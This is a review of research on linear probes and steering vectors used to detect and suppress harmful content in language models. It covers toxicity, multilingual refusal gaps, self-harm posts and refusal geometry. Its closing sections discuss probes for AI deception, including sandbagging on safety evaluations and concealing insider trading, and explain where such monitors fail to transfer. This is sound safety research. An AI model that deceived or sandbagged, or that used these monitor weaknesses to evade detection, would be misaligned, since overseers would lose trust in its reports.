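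The dispute does matter for what happens to concepts that don't get their own representation. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so a single car neuron stood for many kinds of car. If language models treat rare harms the same way, a probe would tend to confuse a harm with closely related topics, such as poisoning with ordinary toxicology, rather than with unrelated ones. This is a guess based on image models, but it fits the trouble Schwarz's probes had with matched pairs.

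Trained probes are still useful even when a model has readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Frequency in the training data

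Limited room gives common concepts an advantage in theory. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for that advantage in real models. They analysed 24 factual relations, each of which links a subject to an object, as "capital city" links France to Paris. For each relation they asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

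o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer, and o is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. To find them, the researchers took eight examples of the relation and computed, for each one, how much every entry of o would change if each entry of s changed slightly. W is the average of the eight resulting tables, and b is the average of what remains of o after subtracting each example's table times its s. The layers between s and o are not linear, so one linear map may not suit every subject in a relation.

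The map also provides steering vectors. Suppose each activation has two numbers, W doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged, and b is (1, 0). France at (1, 2) then maps to Paris at (3, 2), and Japan at (2, 1) maps to Tokyo at (5, 1). Changing the answer from Paris to Tokyo requires adding (2, −1) to the output. Inverting W gives (1, −1) as the vector to add to the activation for France.

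Merullo and colleagues' main measure, the causality score, is the share of such edits that switch the model's prediction to the other object, such as from the trumpet to the guitar for the instrument Miles Davis played. They preferred it to checking whether the map reproduces the model's own answers, because early in training a model often gives the same answer to everything, and even a useless map can match that.

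They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. They could do this because the developers of the OLMo models released the data and the order in which the models saw it. The researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms and repeated the measurements at eight points during training. For a third model, GPT-J, they had only total counts.

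The causality score correlated with these joint appearances at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with the frequency of the object alone. Once the average pair in a relation had appeared together often enough, the average causality score exceeded 0.9, which the researchers count as nearly perfectly linear:

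| Model | Parameters | Joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The timing of those appearances made no difference. As early as 41 billion tokens into training, about 2% of the way through, relations that had appeared often enough had good linear maps. Some relations had good maps with fewer appearances, so the thresholds are not strict requirements.

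### Knowledge without a linear handle

When a relation is rare in the training data, edits based on a linear map may fail simply because the model never learned the facts. This is a reasonable explanation for most relations, because the model's accuracy and the success rate of the edits rose together and ended within 11 percentage points of each other on average. It fits less well for stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average in the whole training set. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

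So the model had the knowledge and used it, but no single linear map controlled it consistently. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls which constellation a star is in. It may have learned the stars more or less one by one, without the shared rule that a linear map captures. Relations between products and their makers, also rare, showed a similar gap between what the model knew and what a linear map could control.

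This is a problem for safeguards because question-answering tests would suggest that the model represents a topic well, but steering would then fail in more than half of cases. However, the 44% score is well above zero, and each map came from only eight examples, so a better method might find more structure.

Linear structure can also apparently form before the model answers reliably. At one point in training, the map for the relation between a food and its country of origin had a causality score of 65%, while the model's accuracy was only 42%.

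Newer models show a related gap between reading a concept and changing it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted similar maps from things to their categories, such as Tokyo to Japan, using only examples that the models answered correctly. In Qwen3-14B, the resulting directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but using them to switch an organism to another category worked in only 12% of cases. Similar edits can work far better than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, they worked 56% of the time across all subjects, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

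### From facts to harms

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would have required retraining models on altered data, which was too expensive, although a separate experiment has varied the share of toxic text in a small model's training data. Common relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. For example, facts about countries are common, but they also appear in many kinds of text, and Jiang and colleagues' illustration suggests that this variety matters apart from frequency.

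The researchers also tried to estimate frequency from linearity. Their predictor, trained on OLMo-7B, estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. It was barely better than guessing for joint appearances of subject and object, the count most closely tied to linearity. Some individual estimates were far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the predictor gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The predictor is therefore a poor tool for finding out whether a closed training set contained enough examples of some harm for a linear direction to form.

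Extending the argument from facts to harms is its least certain step. A program can count the subjects and objects of "capital city", but it can't do the same for "helps a poisoner", because a text can express that concept without any particular pair of words. Merullo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with eight commonsense relations, such as the one between "researching history" and "historian". The correlation between frequency and causality fell to 0.42, perhaps because how often the terms appeared together no longer tracked how often the text expressed the relation.

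The specific thresholds therefore do not carry over to harm categories. They also come from three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger training sets would help with some rare concepts, but perhaps not enough. At the same rate, a pair that appears 21 times in 2 trillion tokens would appear about 210 times in 20 trillion, well below the thousand appearances that OLMo-7B needed.

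## What happens when a harm is weakly encoded

A model that has seen few examples of a harm may still represent it, but with a short vector or one that is nearly the same as the vector for something more common. Both problems make a probe's scores noisier, and overlap also makes steering less precise.

### Noise and side effects

Suppose a model represents "poisoning" with the direction (1, 0) and "medicine" with (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. A text with five units of medicine and no poisoning has the activation (3, 4). A probe that measures activations along (1, 0) gives this text a score of 3, but gives a text with two units of poisoning and no medicine a score of only 2. Any threshold low enough to catch the poisoning text also flags the medical one.

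The same overlap affects steering. Subtracting four units of poisoning from (3, 4) gives (−1, 4), which lowers the activation's component along the medicine direction from 5 to 2.6. That change of −2.4 is α times the cosine between the two directions, or −4 × 0.6. With a cosine of 0.1, the change would have been −0.4. The damage is smaller if later layers correct for the overlap instead of reading medicine directly along its own direction.

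A developer can correct the probe by choosing a direction at right angles to medicine, such as (0.8, −0.6). Medicine then has no effect on the score, but each unit of poisoning adds only 0.8 to it. In general, a corrected probe of length 1 keeps √(1 − c²) of the signal, where c is the cosine between the poisoning and medicine directions. At a cosine of 0.95, it keeps 31% of the signal, while the other noise in the activation is as large as before.

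This loss matters most at the low false positive rates that monitoring requires. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart. AUROC is then 0.98, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 75% of the harmful texts. If 31% of the signal remains, the averages are 0.94 standard deviations apart, AUROC falls to 0.75, and the detection rate at the same false positive rate falls to 8%. A vector with no overlap but only 31% of the length would have the same effect.

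### Adding toxic text to the training data

If rare concepts get worse directions, then adding examples of a harm to the training data should make it easier to detect and steer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea first on a toy transformer (a tiny version of the network behind language models) whose activations had only four entries. Its training data came from three generators, each of which could produce four distinct sequences. The researchers treated the 12 sequences as features, found a direction of length 1 for each, and defined

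overlap of feature i = the largest |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all other features j

Twelve directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions. For N directions in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives

largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)·M))

With N = 12 and M = 4, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Only evenly spread directions can reach it, so giving one feature more room pushes others closer together. In this toy model, overlap in the trained networks averaged about 0.8 even for the ordinary features, which had plentiful data. Overlap was higher for features from a generator that supplied little data, and fell towards 0.8 as the researchers added more.

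Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B from scratch, all on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture.

The researchers trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using 8,960 labelled texts from Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% toxic data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of heads with highly accurate probes rose more noticeably, which matters because the researchers steered only 30 selected heads.

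Steering improved far more. The table compares clean data with the 10% mixture, which gave the best results. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Prediction error on ordinary web text shows how much steering damaged the model in general.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
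|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the one trained only on clean data, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic on Toxigen, scoring 16.3 against the clean-data model's 36.3. The steering raised prediction error by 0.03 in both models. The benefit shrank when more than 10% of the training data was toxic, but the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean-data model.

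The advantage is less clear on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean model gave almost the same combination of toxicity and prediction error. Strong steering raised prediction error by 0.61 in the toxic-data model but only 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the toxic-data model, the side effects should have been smaller there, unless the same setting steered that model more strongly. Li and colleagues measured overlap in the toy model but not in OLMo-1B, so they have not shown that less overlap explains the improvement.

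Other ways of reducing toxicity also worked better after training on toxic data. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, Toxigen toxicity was 27.5 with 10% toxic data and 38.9 with none. For ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the difference was under two points. The toxic data may have improved how the model represents toxicity in general, not just the direction that steering uses.

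#### What this implies for filtering

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data to keep the model from reproducing it. These results suggest that filtering can make toxicity harder to suppress later. Keeping toxic text makes sense only if the developer reliably applies steering or further training, since anyone running the model without them gets the more toxic version. Keeping toxic text is also much easier to justify than keeping dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because toxicity is mostly a manner of writing.

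Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models cope well with unfiltered "junk" text and can even learn from it. This weakens a different argument for filtering, that bad data makes models less capable. But Mohri studied data quality, not toxicity.

An experiment on a model with a billion parameters can't show how much toxic text a large model needs. In the best mixture, 4chan supplied roughly 2 billion tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would see the same number if toxic text made up 0.01% of its data. The proportion and the amount of toxic text rose together in the experiment, so the results can't show which of them matters. If the amount matters, as the frequency thresholds for facts suggest, large models may have seen enough even after filtering.

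Results from OLMo-1B also can't establish how toxic data affects an advanced model's abilities. Its versions scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, so they had little ability that toxic data could reduce. 4chan differs from C4 in slang and format as well as toxicity, so the models may partly have learned a direction for the forum's style.

### Predicting where steering fails

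*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposed a test that takes little compute and could warn a developer that a concept is too weakly encoded to steer before they rely on steering it. Billa took the weights that turn a model's final activation into a next-word prediction, applied them to activations from earlier layers, and counted how often the top prediction was already the right answer. The concept's readability score was the share of right answers at the best layer.

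Billa found that, across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this score and the success of difference-of-means steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 for 24 two-way distinctions, such as Europe or Asia. In Gemma-2-2B, the distinction between Europe and Asia scored 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the target word by up to 20 percentage points. The distinction between dangerous and safe scored zero, and steering raised the probability by only 0.1 points.

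Trained probes could not replace this test. On a separate group of five tasks, including arithmetic and geography, they classified activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering the early layers had no effect. Steering from "London" to "Paris" also had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in Paris. So in these experiments, how well a concept can be read through the model's own output weights predicts whether steering works.

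The correlations somewhat overstate how well the score predicts steering. Many concepts scored near zero and did not steer, which alone produces a high correlation. When Billa kept only concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models, though it was at least 0.84 in the other three. The score and the steering outcome also both concern a single output word, so they would tend to agree. A score of zero for "dangerous or safe" means those words did not become the model's top prediction at any layer. It does not rule out steering a model away from dangerous behaviour, which can involve many different words.

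In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 such behaviours and attitudes in Llama-2-7B-chat, using questions with two possible answers. They recorded the activation for each answer, took the difference, and averaged 250 of these differences into a steering vector. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

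Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to a steering vector of (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine of 0.32 with that vector, so it describes neither well. Steering had smaller effects and moved more questions the wrong way for behaviours with scattered differences, and for behaviours whose positive and negative examples overlapped along the steering vector.

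More examples of the same kind would probably not fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 for most of the behaviours, so a vector can be stable and still be unreliable. The paper also found that different ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 that worked about equally well. This is a reason not to treat any one of them as the model's representation of the behaviour.

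Not every measure of separation predicts how well steering works. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relationship between the distance separating positive and negative examples and how strongly the output showed the behaviour (r = −0.045). This may conflict less with Braun and colleagues' result than it appears to, because Bas and Novak measured the raw distance between the groups, whereas Braun and colleagues compared that distance with the spread within each group. Two widely scattered groups can overlap even when the distance between them is large. The outcomes also differed, since Bas and Novak scored how strongly free-form answers showed a trait, not how much steering had changed them. Still, their result means that a developer can't tell from the length of a difference-of-means vector alone that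 it will steer well.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Languages with little text online provide a natural test of weak encoding, because the harms are familiar but the wording is rare in the training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

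Aziz and colleagues argue that the models still represent harmfulness in low-resource languages. They built a direction for harmfulness from ten high-resource languages and found that it also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower overall, so many did not reach the range associated with refusal.

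If that is right, developers can fix much of the problem by moving the threshold. Aziz and colleagues adjusted a classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, then used it to decide when to steer. Refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The causes of the remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had caught 68% of such requests and triggered steering, but the model answered anyway.

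Aziz and colleagues used harmless requests that were plainly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, suspected that this made the separation too easy, much as broad test data had flattered the probes that Schwarz studied in English. They trained probes on English activations and tested them on translations into nine languages. An easy version paired AdvBench requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions. A hard version used XSTest, where the harmful and harmless requests resemble each other. Their description of XSTest at one point calls the harmful requests safe, apparently by mistake. These are the AUROC scores for some of the languages:

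| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the probes for Qwen were almost perfect on the easy test but barely better than guessing on the hard one, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

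Bad translation could also explain why Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 between the easy and hard tests in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the result matched the original. The three languages scored similarly, so poor overall translation is an unlikely explanation. But the measure counts matching characters across the whole text, and XSTest often depends on one ambiguous word, such as "kill". Mistranslating that word could change the label while barely affecting the measure.

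The way models split words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen used about eight tokens per English word for the Telugu translations and about one for Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for token counts and translation quality, the remaining link between a language's resources and the fall in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. With nine languages, they could not separate these causes. Qwen used about as many tokens per word for Hindi as for Amharic, but AUROC fell much less for Hindi.

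Their test also leaves open whether the models lack the distinction in Amharic. The probes trained only on English, so they could have missed a distinction that lies along a different direction in Amharic. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, provide some evidence that the directions do differ. They computed a difference-of-means vector for harmful requests in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then calculated how much of the English vector reappeared in each of the other languages:

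share retained = (r_English·r_other) / (r_English·r_English)

where each r is the vector for one language. In three models at layer 16, the share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. It was often negative. Native speakers had also rewritten the harmful requests to suit local culture, but this changed the result little, so the language seems to have mattered more than the cultural setting.

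Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training transfers poorly. Their measure compares directions, so a low share shows that an English difference-of-means vector would be poorly suited to separating harmful from harmless requests in Twi. The model may still separate them along a different direction. Aziz and colleagues got better results with a direction averaged over ten languages, which may be less tied to any one of them.

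The studies are reasonably consistent with each other if a coarse signal of harm carries over between languages, with lower scores, while finer distinctions carry over poorly. A developer who validates an English probe on obvious cases would then see good results in Swahili but still deploy a monitor that confuses ordinary questions with dangerous ones. Adjusting the threshold helps with the coarse signal. For the finer distinctions, the developer would need closely matched examples written in each language to test the probe and then perhaps train a new one.

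### Figurative mentions of self-harm

A harm can also be hard to detect in a model's representations when the text is in a language the model knows well. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on English social media posts, using four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 600 posts from the SH-Detection dataset, half of them about self-harm, and 200 posts about self-harm and 200 controls from X-Sensitive. At each model's best layer, the probes' AUROC was 0.92 to 0.97 on SH-Detection but only 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive.

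Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap to figurative language and less clear-cut labels in X-Sensitive. Most of the self-harm posts the probes missed there used metaphors, referred to popular culture, or came from legal or news contexts. Most of the false alarms were posts promoting mental health, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These share vocabulary with posts by people in distress, so the probes seem to have relied heavily on words associated with crisis.

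This explanation is plausible, but the study did not isolate it. The datasets differ in source, labels and size as well as in how figurative they are. If annotators disagreed about what an ambiguous post meant, even a model with a perfect concept of self-harm would score below 1. A better test would compare literal and figurative posts by people whose intentions were known, with other features held constant. The models are also small, and a larger one might understand more of the metaphors.

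The researchers also measured how far apart the two groups' averages were along the difference-of-means direction, in standard deviations. On X-Sensitive, the distance was 1.26 for Llama-3.2-1B. If the two groups form bell curves of equal width, that implies an AUROC of about 0.81, which the trained probe matched. For Gemma-3-4B, the distance was only 0.71, which implies about 0.69, but the probe reached 0.82, the highest score of the four models. The probe could combine faint signals from many parts of the activation, while the difference of means captured only some of them. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not try steering, but a difference-of-means vector for Gemma would rely on the weaker signal.

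## What happens when a concept does not lie along one direction

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and four texts produce the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A text is harmful if the two signs match, so the harmful and harmless texts occupy opposite pairs of corners of a square. No straight line separates the groups, so a linear probe can label at most three of the four points correctly, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever weights it uses. Steering also fails because both groups average to (0, 0), which makes the difference-of-means vector zero, and no other single vector moves both harmful points onto harmless ones. A probe that multiplies the two numbers labels all four texts correctly, since the product is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. Linear probes for "black" in OthelloGPT failed because of this same pattern.

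Researchers use "nonlinear" for several situations that need different remedies. A model may arrange the values of a concept along a curve, as with the days of the week. It may spread a behaviour over several directions, as with refusal. Or a word such as "deception" may cover several things that the model represents separately, perhaps each along its own direction.

### Concepts on a curve

The days of the week lie on a circle, and models calculate with it. The experiments in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. The researchers numbered the days from 0 to 6 and gave day d the position

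(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Researchers trained a linear map from a model's activations to positions that represent days. They then moved an activation to another day's position, set the rest of the activation to its average value, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, the shift was almost as large as when they replaced the whole activation.

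The circle lies in a flat plane, so two linear probes, one for each coordinate, can read it completely. Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in this sense. A single probe divides the plane with a straight line, so it can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

Steering is harder because moving every day of the week forward by one takes a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't provide. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is off the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday.

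It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models in *Spokes, not a Ring* and disagreed. When they moved an activation around the circle in equal steps near the start of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's later activations and output changed little close to each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction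 by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. So a developer who fits a curve through known activations can't assume that a point halfway along it represents a halfway value of the concept.

The curved representations that Lee and colleagues list are mostly of ordered or repeating quantities, such as months, numbers, the periodic table and a token's position in a text. Severity of harm is also graded, and its representation might be curved too, but these studies give no direct evidence of that because none of them concerns a harm.

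### Behaviours with several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged earlier work suggesting that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. They searched for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

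Removing one direction from the activations weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular, because the computation in between mixes them. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that could each be removed while leaving the others almost unchanged at every layer. They found several that each still influenced refusal, so refusal seems to depend on more than one mechanism.

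A linear probe can handle a concept that spans several directions, since its weights can combine them, but it learns those weights from examples. If every training example lies along (1, 0), the probe's weights may also be (1, 0), and a new case at (0, 3) would score zero. More varied examples would fix this without a nonlinear method.

### How similar are different harms?

Harmfulness might have needed a separate direction for every kind of harm, but one study suggests otherwise. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors really occupy. A standard decomposition finds perpendicular directions and a number σ for each, where σ² measures how much of the vectors' total squared length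 lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Steering along the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of general ability at the strongest settings. In Qwen2-7B, steering reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them.

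This is evidence that a broad signal of harm can be close to linear, but the design may have exaggerated the similarity. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts from one dataset and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, so any difference between those two sources would push all 55 vectors the same way. The lists of top-scoring words support this suspicion, since those for "weapon" and "data theft" shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". Combined into one detector, the probes averaged 65% accuracy on unfamiliar data, compared with 90% on familiar data.

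An effective rank of 1 can also hide real differences. Suppose the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) represent two harms. Their total squared length is 202, of which 200 lies along the first coordinate, so their effective rank is 1, but only the second coordinate distinguishes them. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, the new probes were also accurate. Harmfulness could therefore be read from at least two directions, even in this simple test.

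### Deception probes and their thresholds

Deception is the best-studied case in which one direction may not be enough, although the first major result was encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other containing answers to role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation) and concealing insider trading, and measured AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

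The team measured that false positive rate on ordinary chats unrelated to deception. Honest answers in situations that could lead a model to lie might trigger more false alarms. Apollo Research, where the team worked, describes an honest response that the probe flagged for no obvious reason. The deception was also generally obvious from the full transcript, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, so a text monitor could probably have caught much of it. They consider the probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

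A probe with a similar AUROC can have a far lower detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents that use tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of positive cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probes used the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what Gemini agents had done, so they could detect signs of deception in the records but not what was happening inside the agents.

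### Why deception probes transfer poorly

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used some of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In the first, a model that has traded on inside information writes a report about the trade. In the second, it answers a question about the trade. The third contains examples of sandbagging.

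To find out why transfer was uneven, they redescribed the activations using principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and trained several probes:

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all directions | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
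| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | little change | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, best components for the test set | 0.929 | little change | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The figures are AUROCs. The bottom row shows that the activations contained linear information that separated honest from deceptive answers in every dataset. The role-playing probe had put its weight on the wrong directions. On two of the three datasets, a probe with 8 to 15 well-chosen components, whose weights came only from role-playing data, nearly matched the probe trained on the test dataset.

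That result is an upper limit, because Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the test dataset to choose the components. When a language model chose them from their descriptions, without any test data, it recovered 78% of the possible improvement on the insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. A probe that does well within one dataset can also be using cues specific to that dataset, so the bottom row is weaker evidence of a concept of deception than it appears.

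*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 in Gemma 3 models, while using five or more recovered the signal. But the single direction was the first principal component, along which the activations vary most, and this need not be the best direction for detecting deception. Ordinary linear probes, which also use one direction each, scored at least 0.998 on clean data in the same study. Even a linear probe on five components uses one direction, because it combines them into a single weighted sum. The result therefore shows that deception is not the main way in which the activations vary, but not that detecting it requires a nonlinear probe.

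In the study, probes trained on one domain of deception failed on others, and choosing a different layer did not solve the problem. Their performance also dropped sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Removing information about how uncertain the model was about its next word lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not merely detecting that uncertainty.

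### One word for several concepts

Varying the style of the examples does not help if they all show the same kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* by changing the instructions used to train probes in Gemma-2-9B. The usual method gives a model the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two apart from activations before the end of the statement, so it has to rely on the instruction's effect rather than on whether the statement is true.

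Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of statements 2.5%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration, and tested the probes on ten datasets. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which means it tended to score honest answers above deceptive ones. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. On a game in which the model had to lie convincingly, the AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.985.

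The average gain was 0.108, but Natarajan and colleagues got this figure by trying all the specialised probes on each dataset and reporting the best one, so some of the improvement could be luck. A developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception would not know which probe to choose.

The better evidence for several concepts of deception is that the probes for the 16 kinds fell into four groups, and scores within each group rose and fell together. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave nearly the same scores, while those for concealment, bluffing and overt lies belonged to another group. The groups do not match obvious human distinctions, and some may reflect the wording of the instructions. Still, they suggest that the model distinguishes more than one kind of deception, but fewer than 16.

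A related mismatch affects probes for truth. Berger (2026) argues in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that using these probes to detect deception assumes that deceiving means saying something false. Models can also mislead with true statements. A seller who answers a question about a car's brakes by praising its new tyres has not lied, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss the deception.

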